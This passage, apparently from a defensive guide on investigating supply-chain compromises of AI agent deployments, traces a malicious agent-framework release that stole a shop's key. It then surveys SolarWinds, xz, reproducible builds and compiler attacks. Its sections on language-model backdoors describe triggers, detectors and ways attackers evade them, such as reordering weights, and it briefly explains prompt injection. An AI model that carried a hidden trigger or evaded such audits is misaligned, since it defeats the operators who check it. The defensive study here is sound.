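| 15 | 1.26.1 | 1.26.0 | 17 November, 21:04, to 18 November, 09:31 |
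| 16 | 1.26.0 | 1.26.0 | From 18 November, 09:31 |

Inspecting the running container would be quicker, but on 1 December that container holds 1.26.0, so the package would seem uncompromised. This mistake is easy to spot in a finished report, which will give one version for a fortnight that included several builds, or a range of versions instead of a specific one.

### Making the comparisons

The investigator first compares the image saved from 17 November with record 15. Every line matches, because the shop made record 15 from that build. Comparing record 15 with record 14 is more useful. Apart from the digest of the container image itself, the base image, agent-framework, and the regex library have changed.

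Next, the investigator checks the contents of record 15 against lists of known malicious versions, files and digests. SafeDep, Read and Taylor between them supply enough detail to identify each release:

| | 1.26.0 (genuine) | 1.26.1 | 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on PyPI | Ready-to-install file and source archive | Ready-to-install file only | Ready-to-install file only |
| Size of ready-to-install file | 6,681 bytes | 10,402 bytes | 10,449 bytes |
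| SHA-256 digest begins | 14267ec8 | d27fa344 | 3d20a8bc |
| Added startup file | None | agent_framework_meta.pth | af_runtime_diag.pth |
| Added program | None | agent_framework_meta/_telemetry.py | af_runtime_diag.py |

The attacker renamed the files between the two releases, so a search for only one set of names would miss the other release. Genuine copies also contain a folder called agent_framework_meta, so the folder by itself is not a sign of infection.

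For the third comparison, the investigator tests the record against an independent source. Provenance does not help, since SafeDep found that PyPI held none for the genuine 1.26.0 either. But Read noted on the day of the attack that Microsoft's source repository had no tag for 1.26.1. There was also no core package numbered 1.26.1, although Microsoft normally publishes agent-framework together with a core package of the same version. The shop's investigator cannot repeat the repository check, because Microsoft has taken the repository offline as a precaution. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that the company had announced no date for reopening it.

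Comparing the number of packages in the lockfile with the number of results in the investigator's worksheet shows whether a package was skipped. If the lockfile lists 140 packages and the worksheet contains 139 results, someone has to find the missing one. Without this count, an investigator might well check only agent-framework-core, since it contains the code that the scaffold uses. Its version and digest are the same in all three records and match those on PyPI, so the framework would appear untouched.

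### Looking for an authorised cause

Most differences are ordinary updates. For each one, the investigator asks who at the shop chose it and whether the supplier issued it. Suppose the shop's change log has a request for the new base image, and the maintainers of regex confirm that they published the new release. But nobody at the shop chose agent-framework 1.26.1, and Microsoft says it did not issue it.

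The change log contains an approved request to rebuild the image on 17 November, and an investigator could mistake it for approval of everything that the build brought in. A permitted version range can mislead in the same way, because it allows updates that nobody has reviewed. A program that merges updates automatically can also mislead, and Taylor mentions this as another way that users received the malicious versions. A reviewer can recognise such errors when one approval is used to explain several unrelated differences, or when the approver is an automated account.

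### Testing the link to the harm

A malicious package may have nothing to do with the incident. To connect the two, the investigator needs a route from the package to the stolen key, evidence that the program used that route, and timing that fits.

The shop gives the key to the agent in a variable called ORDERS_DB_KEY, which the program would have collected because the name contains "KEY". The network log shows a connection to webhook.site at 21:04 UTC on 17 November, just as the new container started, and no other part of the agent uses that service. The investigator can confirm the route by installing the saved package on an isolated machine with a fake key, redirecting webhook.site to a local program that records what it receives, and starting Python.

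It is uncertain whether the attacker received the shop's request. According to Read, the attacker used a free webhook.site address, which captured at most 50 requests in total. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the two versions, based only on the package's average download rate. The program sent a new request each time Python started, so a few busy build machines could have sent many of the 50. Because the connection was encrypted, the shop's network log does not show whether the service accepted the data.

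The kind of credential also affects the answer. According to Help Net Security, StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed that the program's requests for new tokens succeeded. KBY Technologies cites JFrog's finding that the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for automated builds, was malformed and would have failed. Such tokens also usually expire within a day, so a thief could not have used one two weeks later, but could have used it before it expired to create longer-lasting access. The key orders-read-07 had no expiry date, so it would still have worked.

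The investigator should also find out who else held the key. If a developer kept a copy on a laptop, the thief may have taken it from there. Investigators who skip this step typically describe the malware at length in their reports but never explain how it reached the stolen key.

### Stating a finding

A plain "yes" or "no" would hide how much is still uncertain. The shop could use a scale like this one for the incident as a whole:

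| Grade | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Excluded | Records from the time show that the altered part never ran, or could not have reached what was harmed |
| Undetermined | The records cannot show whether the agent contained the altered part |
| Possible | The agent contained the altered part, but nothing connects it with the harm |
| Probable | The altered part ran and behaved in a way that would explain the harm, no rival explanation fits as well, and one link is missing |
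| Confirmed | Evidence covers every link |

If nobody else held a copy of the key, the shop's case is probable. It would be confirmed if the police obtained the captured requests from webhook.site and found orders-read-07 among them. The finding should name this missing evidence so that later readers know what could change it. The most common mistake investigators make here is writing "excluded" when they mean "undetermined". The mistake shows in reports that say "we found no sign of compromise" without listing what the investigators were able to examine.

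### The same investigation with poorer records

The shop reached this result because it had kept digests, build logs and network logs. With fewer records, it would have had to end its investigation earlier.

Suppose first that the manifest lists only the permitted range, `==1.26.*`, and that the shop has deleted the old image. The range allows 1.26.0, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, and the record would look the same whichever one the build installed. An investigator who knows that a build ran at 20:52 can infer that it probably installed 1.26.1, because pip normally picks the newest permitted version available at the time. But the build could also have taken 1.26.0 from a cache. Without the build time, the investigator would have no reason to single out 17 November. The shop should still replace its keys as a precaution, but its finding would be undetermined.

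If the records list resolved versions, the investigator sees 1.26.1 in record 15. Microsoft never released a genuine 1.26.1, so in this attack the version number is enough to identify the malicious code. The session numbers show that the image ran for about twelve hours, and since the scaffold runs on Python, the stealing program almost certainly started. But nothing shows that it sent any data, so the finding would be "possible".

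File digests and build logs add the details that connect the package to the theft:

| Question | Range only | Resolved versions | Digests and build logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the shop install a malicious release? | Cannot tell | Yes, 1.26.1 | Yes, the file whose digest begins d27fa344 |
| When, and from where? | Cannot tell | Between records 14 and 15 | At 20:52 UTC, from PyPI |
| Did the program run? | Cannot tell | Almost certainly | Yes, and it contacted the attacker's address |
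| Which keys could it reach? | Any key in use since 16 November | Any key in use while record 15 applied | The keys given to the test job and to the running container |
| Finding | Undetermined | Possible | Probable |

The logs are more useful than the digest in this case. The digest would have been essential if someone had replaced the file without changing its version number, for example on an internal mirror.

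### Evidence for other causes

The shop's investigator also has to consider explanations that involve no altered component. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or other text that the agent reads, and the model follows them. EchoLeak was an attack of this kind. Operator error and ordinary model failure can also expose customers' data, and each cause tends to leave different evidence:

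| Cause | Components | Activity log | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised component | At least one shows an unexplained change or is on a list of malicious versions | May show nothing, if the component acts without the model | From the moment the altered part runs, whatever customers write |
| Prompt injection | All match | Contains text with instructions, followed by a tool call that carries them out | Only in sessions that include the text |
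| Operator error | One differs, and an employee made the change, or a permission was too wide from the start | Shows the agent acting within the permissions it had | From the employee's change onwards |
| Ordinary model failure | All match | Shows a wrong action that no input asked for | Now and then, in sessions with nothing else in common |

The program that stole orders-read-07 ran beside the agent and did not involve the model, so it left traces only in the files and the network log. The activity log for 17 November contains no tool call that read the variable and none that sent it anywhere. If someone had stolen orders-read-07 through a prompt injection, the activity log would probably contain both.

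Rerunning the agent helps distinguish a prompt injection from a model failure. The investigator repeats the affected session several times with the suspicious text and several times without it, using the same versions and harmless copies of the tools. If the agent sends out data in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text is almost certainly the cause. Reproducing a rare failure takes many more runs. An error that happens once in 50 sessions has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 reruns, and the investigator needs 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

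The causes can also combine. A poisoned tool description is an altered component, but it works by giving the model instructions, so the investigator will find both a changed digest and a tool call that followed those instructions. In the attack on Cline, a prompt injection probably came first and led to the malicious release. The investigator should list the causes in the order they acted.

### Why a clean version does not end the incident

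The shop has been running the genuine 1.26.0 since 18 November, but the thief was still using the shop's key on 1 December. IT-Administrator reports that the malware did not install itself permanently in the operating system and was active only while its files remained among the installed packages. Removing those files stops further theft but does not revoke credentials already stolen.

Taylor tells affected users to replace every credential that the environment could reach and to rebuild from a clean image rather than downgrade the package in place. If the shop issues new keys while an infected container is still running, the malware may send them to the attacker the next time Python starts. The shop should therefore isolate or remove every infected copy first, then change the keys from a machine that never had the package. Infected copies may remain in old images, package caches and internal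 mirrors, and any of these could put 1.26.1 into a later build.

Replacing stored keys does not cancel tokens that a cloud service has already issued, StepSecurity warns, according to Help Net Security. The shop should also check which workflows and machines its cloud accounts trust, and whether anyone has added a user or widened a permission. It must search the logs from 17 November onwards, because a thief could have created a second way in long before the misuse that somebody noticed.

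The attacker's access to PyPI is a separate problem. PyPI's removal of 1.26.1 did not prevent the upload of 1.26.2 two minutes later. Microsoft recommends pinning agent-framework to 1.26.0, but SafeDep notes that this version accepts any release below 2.0 of four related packages, including agent-framework-openai. On 18 November the suspicious account could still publish to all four, although none had a new release since the account appeared. The shop can avoid installing new releases that could be compromised by enforcing a complete lockfile with digests from before 17 November.

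### Rehearsing the investigation

A team can test whether its records are good enough by having an outsider plant harmless changes in a copy of the agent, then trying to find them. The outsider uses fake keys and writes the time and digest of each change in a sealed list. The team is told only about a symptom, such as someone using a fake key on Tuesday, and works with the logs it would have in a real incident.

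Different changes test different parts of the procedure:

| Planted change | What the team has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| A package moves up one version and back again the next day | Examine the whole interval, not just the current state |
| One file changes in a package that keeps its version number | Compare digests |
| A harmless startup file appears beside an unchanged core package | Check every package |
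| A test tool server sends an extra sentence in a description | Compare the text that the model received |
| An environment variable raises the refund limit | Compare settings that are not in any file |
| A package receives a properly approved update | Find the approval and accept it |

The organiser records how many of the planted changes the team finds and how many minutes into the exercise it finds each one. The organiser also counts false alarms, including any about the approved update. In some rounds the organiser should plant nothing and use a symptom from an ordinary model failure, because a team that expects an attack every time may learn to report one when there is none.

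Suppose the team finds seven of ten changes, half of them within 40 minutes, and the three it misses are all in text from tool servers. The organization then knows it has to save tool definitions more often. Even a perfect score would not show that the team finds nearly every change, because a team that finds only 74% of such changes in the long run would still find all ten in about one of every 20 exercises.

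Speed is easiest to measure with a smaller drill. The organiser picks a package and version at random from an old lockfile and asks where it ran in the past 90 days. The shop needed this kind of answer on the evening of 17 November. If it had worked out within an hour that the running container included 1.26.1, it could have replaced orders-read-07 that night, two weeks before anyone misused it.

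## When the recorded version was already compromised

The shop's investigator identified agent-framework 1.26.1 partly by comparing record 15 with record 14, which the shop had made the day before the attack. If the shop had kept no manifest until record 15, the malicious package would have been part of the reference state, and every later check of the package would have found a match.

A public list would still have exposed that package, because SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes after it appeared. Two earlier attacks stayed hidden for much longer. Anyone who recorded the current version before those attacks were discovered recorded one with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets an attacker in or changes what a program does.

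### SolarWinds and xz

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders first entered SolarWinds' network on 4 September 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). In October 2019 they altered a version of Orion to test whether they could insert code, according to Dark Reading's *More SolarWinds Attack Details Emerge*, then began inserting a backdoor called Sunburst on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the builds in June 2020.

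They did this without changing the source code that developers saw. A program called Sunspot waited on the build server for the compiling tool to start, then replaced one source file before the compiler read it, as Rapid7 (2021) explains. When the build ended, Sunspot put the original file back. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it also had safeguards to stop the build from failing, since a failed build might have drawn a developer's attention.

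SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but the attackers had already made their change. According to SC Media, two customers contacted support about what now looks like the same attack, but SolarWinds did not recognise it at the time. The security firm FireEye, an Orion customer, found the backdoor in December 2020, nearly ten months after the attackers first inserted it, while investigating a break-in on its own network. FireEye had noticed the break-in because someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

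The second attack was on xz, a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0, from late February 2024, and 5.6.1, from 9 March, contained malicious code, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Freund, a software engineer, exposed it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He had noticed that remote logins to his Debian test systems used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then found the backdoor in xz's own releases.

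Signatures did not help here because the attacker was probably one of the project's own maintainers. Freund, quoted in Delalande (2024), thought a break-in on the maintainer's system was less likely because the person responsible had been active for weeks and had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Liguori (2024) pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and so could have altered older releases too.

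### Rebuilding a package from source

Independent parties can detect an attack like the one on SolarWinds if the software has a reproducible build. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, gives the definition: anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can create bit-for-bit identical copies of the software. For Debian, a widely used version of Linux, the check works as follows:

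1. Debian's build server compiles a package and saves a file listing the exact version of the compiler and every other package it used.
2. An independent machine recreates that environment and compiles the same source.
3. The independent machine compares its result with the package that Debian distributes.
4. If the two differ, someone looks for the cause.

Most differences are harmless. Levsen says the most common causes are timestamps and the folder where the software was built. But if somebody had compiled Orion's stored source on a clean machine, the result would have lacked Sunburst. Only SolarWinds could have done this, because Orion's source code is not public.

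Levsen gives these rates for May 2026:

| Collection | Packages for any processor | Packages for standard 64-bit PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next Debian release | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Trixie, the current stable release | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.9% | 82.7% |

The last row covers few packages, but these are security updates, which operators install quickly and with little review. A separate test by Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, gives 95.4% for forky on standard PCs. That test is stricter because it varies the build conditions.

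Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. The shop could choose a Debian base image and run debian-repro-status to list the packages in it that fail to reproduce. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 packages failed.

Far fewer Python packages can be reproduced exactly. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises *No Snake Oil*, a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI. The study used two automated tools, and only 15.4% of the packages rebuilt by one and 19.1% of those rebuilt by the other were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds with equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% for one tool and 78.9% for the other. The shop therefore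 can't treat a mismatch between a rebuilt Python package and the published one as a sign of an attack.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Reproducible Builds reports that researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, had once reproduced exactly. They could rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, which is about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An operator that wants this evidence should have the rebuild done when it adopts a version, rather than after an incident.

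### Comparing a release with its repository

A rebuild would not have exposed the xz backdoor if it started from the official release archive, since the malicious code was already in the archive. The attacker had put most of the code in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files (listed in Patrakov, 2024). The part that activated it during the build existed only in the release archive, so people who read the repository saw some odd test data but no code that used it.

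A checker can look for this kind of addition by finding the repository revision behind a release and comparing the two file by file. Some files will exist only in the release, and others will have the same name but different contents. Many of these differences are harmless, because release tools often generate files, so the checker needs an explanation for each one.

Finding the source revision that matches a release can be difficult. In *VCAligner*, Li and colleagues studied 2,984 popular Python packages. Version tags appeared to lead to the right revision for 85% of them. For the other 15%, a checker relying on tags would have had to examine more than 10.3 million revisions. Their tool indexes file contents and looks up the released files in that index, which cuts the number to under 65,000.

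If the xz attacker had put all the malicious code in the repository, the release would have matched the repository. Someone would then have had to recognise the code as malicious by reading it or noticing its effects.

### A compiler that hides its own alteration

Rebuilders can also be fooled if they all use the same altered compiler. Ken Thompson explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source code. One adds a secret password to the login program whenever the compiler builds it. The other adds both rules to the compiler whenever it builds a new copy of itself from source. The attacker builds and installs this version, then deletes the rules from the source.

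The source code of both programs is now clean. But when the installed compiler compiles the compiler's source code, it puts the rules back and produces another altered compiler. Independent rebuilders who use the installed compiler will all produce the same compromised login program and report that their digests match.

David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and developed it in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler, T, from a different origin to check a suspect compiler, A. In the simplest case, where A compiles its own source code, the steps are:

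| Step | Compiler used | Source code compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A's source | Should be identical to A |
| 2 | T | A's source | A new compiler, B |
| 3 | B | A's source | A new compiler, C |

The checker then compares C with A. B will differ from A because T translates source code differently, but B should behave as A's source specifies. So when B compiles that source, the result, C, should be the compiler that an uncompromised A would have produced. If A contains Thompson's rules, C will lack them and the two files will differ.

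The method assumes that T contains no hidden rules that affect A's source, although T may be malicious in other ways. It also assumes that T can compile that source, that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the computer and programs that carry out the check are trustworthy. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used free compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. An attacker would have had to alter both compilers in compatible ways to avoid detection. A match still shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which could be malicious.

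### Why nobody can rebuild a model's weights

The shop cannot check a downloaded language model in these ways. Most developers publish a model's weights but not all its training data. Even if the shop had the data and code, repeating the training could occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

The new weights would also differ from the old ones. The rounding differences that make one model's replies vary between machines also occur in training, and they grow over many thousands of updates because each update starts from the result of the last. Two runs without tampering would therefore normally produce different digests. Researchers can fix the order of operations and repeat small runs exactly on the same hardware, but training this way is slower and hard to reproduce on other machines.

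Even an exact repetition of the training run would not show whether the model has a backdoor. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, the second run would produce the same backdoor.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key with which it can slightly change any application and reverse the decision. If the classifier h answers +1 or −1, the key turns an application x into a very similar one, x′, for which

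h(x′) = −h(x)

Their first result concerns an auditor who can only send inputs to the classifier. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by building in a hidden check for a digital signature, so that only someone with the signing key can trigger it. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient auditor (one whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier) can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The result does not cover auditors who can read the weights, and they might find the added check.

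The second result does cover such an auditor, even one who also has the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions and trains a simple rule on the results. The attacker follows the training procedure but chooses the random numbers in a special way. An efficient auditor could tell the attacker's classifier from an honestly trained one only by solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a solution would also solve long-standing problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar proof for random networks with a single hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

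These proofs, which cover an auditor who can read the weights, do not apply to modern language models. Under their assumptions, though, they rule out a test that finds every backdoor in every kind of classifier. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the limit on the auditor's computing time for a certain class of deep networks. According to Khilar's summary of the result in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), even an auditor with unlimited computing power and all the weights could not detect the backdoor.

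*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers have less freedom if they can only poison training data. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples, labelled as triggering or not, to teach a model when to misbehave. A defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn.

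However, the proof assumes that the defender already has some inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an operator who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as someone with stolen access to a model's publishing account could.

### How detectors search for backdoors

Researchers usually study language model backdoors that respond to a trigger, a phrase or topic that switches on the hidden behaviour. Some detectors need only the suspect model, while others also need the base model, the earlier version that someone fine-tuned (trained further) to produce the suspect.

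Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner of the first kind. The scanner feeds the model special markers from its chat template, which often makes a backdoored model repeat fragments of the data that taught it the backdoor. It then cuts these fragments into short phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its reply unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

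*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests another detector that needs no base model. It checks a model's weights for signs of direct editing and gives a probability that the model was edited.

Khilar's method compares a suspect with its base. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each word fragment in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score to

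z = (score in the suspect − average in harmless versions) / standard deviation in harmless versions

Suppose "ledger" scores 9 in the suspect, while its average in five harmless versions is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 10. A common word that scores 20 against an average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2 has a z of only 0.5, so "ledger" ranks higher. In one of Khilar's tests, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 fragments.

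Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Their best method subtracts the base weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern inside the model that the change responds to, the matching u is what the model adds to its internal state in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the parts with the largest σ and translates each u into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

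### How well they work

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft's scanner. The other figures come from the papers that propose the methods.

| Method | Also needs | Backdoors tested | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | Triggers that produce a fixed reply | Detected 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 harmless models |
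| Detector in *Lazare, veni foras* | Nothing | Direct edits to the weights | Detected 32 of 35 models | 10 of 31 harmless models |
| Khilar | Base model and a few harmless fine-tuned versions | A phrase that makes the model agree with users' wrong answers | Ranked part of the trigger first in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 harmless models |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base model | A fixed reply, talk of whales (two triggers), compliance with harmful requests, and hostility to one person | Ranked a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, because the score is not a detector |

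Microsoft's test produced no false alarms, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless model in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5% of the time. Microsoft also acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. In a test with six models trained to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of them.

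Triggers that consist of a topic may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off.

The detector in *Lazare, veni foras* would raise too many false alarms for routine use. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had the kind of backdoor it detects, the detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 319 harmless models. An operator could still use it to decide which models to examine further.

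Khilar wrote down the method before creating the test models, which makes the 14 successes more convincing. But the models were small, with under half a billion weights each, and the task was artificial. Khilar cites earlier work in which another kind of weight-based detector separated poisoned from harmless models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. Khilar also attacked the method by penalising the model during training for leaving the traces that the method looks for. The method then failed to recover the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time.

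Petrowitsch and colleagues found 11 of 12 backdoors, but they knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" among many unrelated words, and so might find fewer. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections showed up in the controls too, so these came from fine-tuning in general and not from the backdoor.

Attackers can hide from this method by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match. The model works as before, but most of its weights have moved, so subtracting the base no longer isolates the change. Reordering does not affect methods that compare the two models' internal activity or outputs on ordinary text. But an attacker can hide the backdoor from these methods by training the model to behave like its base whenever the trigger is absent, which barely affects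 the comparison of weights. No method in the study resisted both tricks, so an auditor should use at least one of each kind.

### Going back to an older version

Comparing the compromised version with one from before the attack shows what changed. For xz, an investigator could have compared 5.6.0 with the previous release and seen the new test files. For a model, detectors that compare it with its base model can find only what fine-tuning added, so they would miss a backdoor that was already in the base.

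The older version has to predate the attacker's first access, which may be long before the first harmful release. By November 2019, the SolarWinds attackers had been inside the network for two months and had already practised inserting code, so a copy from that month could not be assumed safe even though it was older than Sunburst. The investigator also needs evidence that the old copy is still the original. Liguori's warning about older xz releases applied to copies downloaded after the attack. An operator that had recorded a release's digest in 2023 could check whether anyone had altered the file since then.

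An older starting point is more likely to be clean but adds more legitimate changes to sort through. If the investigator has a clear symptom to test for, such as slow logins, they can halve the range with each test. With 32 releases after a known good one, they would test the sixteenth, then the eighth or the twenty-fourth, and find the first bad release in five tests. Old versions often have known security flaws, so the investigator should run them only on an isolated machine.

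Sometimes an investigator has no trusted version to start from. A package may have been malicious from its first release, or a developer's first model may have no earlier version to compare it with. The shop never had the files for its hosted model or the e-mail company's server. If nobody can rebuild the component or compare it with something independent, the investigator should record whether it was compromised as "undetermined", even when every digest matches the manifest.

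## When the evidence has gone

An investigation can also fail when the manifest is sound. The shop's record for 16 November may describe exactly what the shop approved, but the investigator still has to find out what ran afterwards. The evidence for that may be gone, because attackers delete files, registries withdraw malicious releases, and companies routinely erase old machines and logs.

### Malware that cleans up after itself

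Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026 an attacker gained access to its lead maintainer's PC. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, reports the maintainer's account of a deception involving impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

The attacker then published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) explains that the attacker delivered the malware through an extra dependency listed in these versions, plain-crypto-js, rather than putting it in axios itself. npm automatically ran that package's installation script, which installed malware for Windows, macOS or Linux, then deleted itself and left a clean-looking package file behind. According to Field Effect, the attacker had earlier published a harmless version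 of plain-crypto-js so that the package would seem to have a normal history.

An investigator who opened the package's folder the next day would have found no installation script. A list of file digests made after the installation would not have helped, because it would have matched the cleaned folder. An operator therefore needs to record the digest of the downloaded archive before any of its scripts run, and preferably keep the archive itself. Comparing the archive with the folder then shows which files disappeared. The lockfile is also useful, because it would list plain-crypto-js, which genuine axios releases do not use.

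The script cannot reach evidence that has already left the machine. Staff at Elastic, the security company where Desimone works, had received alerts from a computer that had installed the package, but did not know how the infection had started. The explanation came from a tool that Desimone had built three days earlier. The tool downloads new releases of 15,000 popular packages without running them, compares each with the previous release, and has a language model judge whether the changes look malicious.

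npm has since closed this particular route. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on supply chain attacks, note that npm's version 12, from July 2026, does not run installation scripts by default. A malicious package can still run code when a program loads it.

Datadog Security Labs reports that the axios attacker also deleted two public reports of the compromise from the project's GitHub page. Another maintainer tried to respond but could not revoke the stolen account's access because it had more permissions than their own. Investigators should save dated copies of public reports of a compromise as soon as they see them.

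### Names that point somewhere else

Trivy is a program that scans software for known security flaws. Many projects run it through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub's automated jobs, and choose the step's version by tag. On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP moved nearly all of these tags to malicious code that stole credentials from the jobs. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) puts the number at 75 of 76.

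A project's own files looked the same before, during and after the attack, because they contained only the tag. Once the maintainers have repaired a tag, anyone who looks it up gets clean code, even if a job used the malicious code on 19 March. The solution is to refer to the full identifier of a commit, which is a digest and so cannot lead to different contents:

```yaml
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@<version tag>    # can move
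uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@<full commit>    # cannot move
```

Projects that used a tag may still be able to recover the commit from the job's log, since GitHub normally prints the commit it downloaded.

Container images have the same weakness. In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that lets software reach many companies' language models through one interface. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the labels v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable pointed to the malicious build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. An operator who recorded only "main-stable" cannot tell which build its agent started that day.

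A PyPI release can change even when its exact version number stays the same, because a release may consist of several files and PyPI used to accept additional ones at any time. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Vanderlee and Carrera.

### Releases that the registry has removed

When a registry withdraws a malicious release to protect users, it also removes the copy an investigator would want to examine. According to SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack*, npm removed the malicious axios versions at 03:29 UTC on 31 March and replaced plain-crypto-js with a placeholder at 04:26. Anyone who downloads that package from npm today gets the placeholder.

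If a maintainer yanks a release from PyPI, installers skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. If PyPI's staff quarantine a project, nobody can install it while they investigate. Deleting a release removes it from the index. PyPI's public change log still shows when someone uploaded or removed a release, and npm normally keeps the publication times of removed versions. These records help to date an attack but do not contain the malicious code.

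Sometimes the file itself remains available for a while after it is deleted. PyPI deleted two malicious LiteLLM versions in March 2026, but the files could still be downloaded from their direct addresses, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). OSV (2026), a public database of security advisories, preserves one of those addresses. The long string in it, which begins 795fb699, is the file's digest under another hash function, BLAKE2. An operator that kept its own copy could still confirm that it had the malicious file by computing the copy's BLAKE2 digest and comparing the two.

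Nobody should rely on an old address continuing to work. Security companies also keep samples from well-known attacks, but are less likely to have one from an attack that nobody noticed at the time. The dependable solution is to download packages through the operator's own mirror, which keeps a copy of each. When a registry withdraws a release, the operator should block the mirror from serving it but keep the file.

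### Deleted machines and expired logs

Many companies build software on temporary machines. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend deleting each build machine after a single job, so that malware cannot remain and affect the next job. This is good advice, but deleting the machine also deletes the downloaded packages, temporary files and memory contents. The job's log may then be the only evidence left, and GitHub deletes these logs after 90 days by default.

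A missing log can easily look like a clean result. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) offered users a script, contributed by a member of the community, that searches the logs of a company's GitHub jobs for the two malicious versions. The script has three weaknesses:

- If GitHub refuses to supply a log or no longer has it, the script skips that job without a warning. A company whose logs had all expired would see "No matches found."
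- It searches for jobs that ran between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, although LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00.
- Its search pattern recognises "litellm-1.82.7", which is how pip reports an installation, but not "litellm==1.82.7", which is how the popular installer uv reports it.

The script should have counted the logs it could not read and listed those jobs as undetermined.

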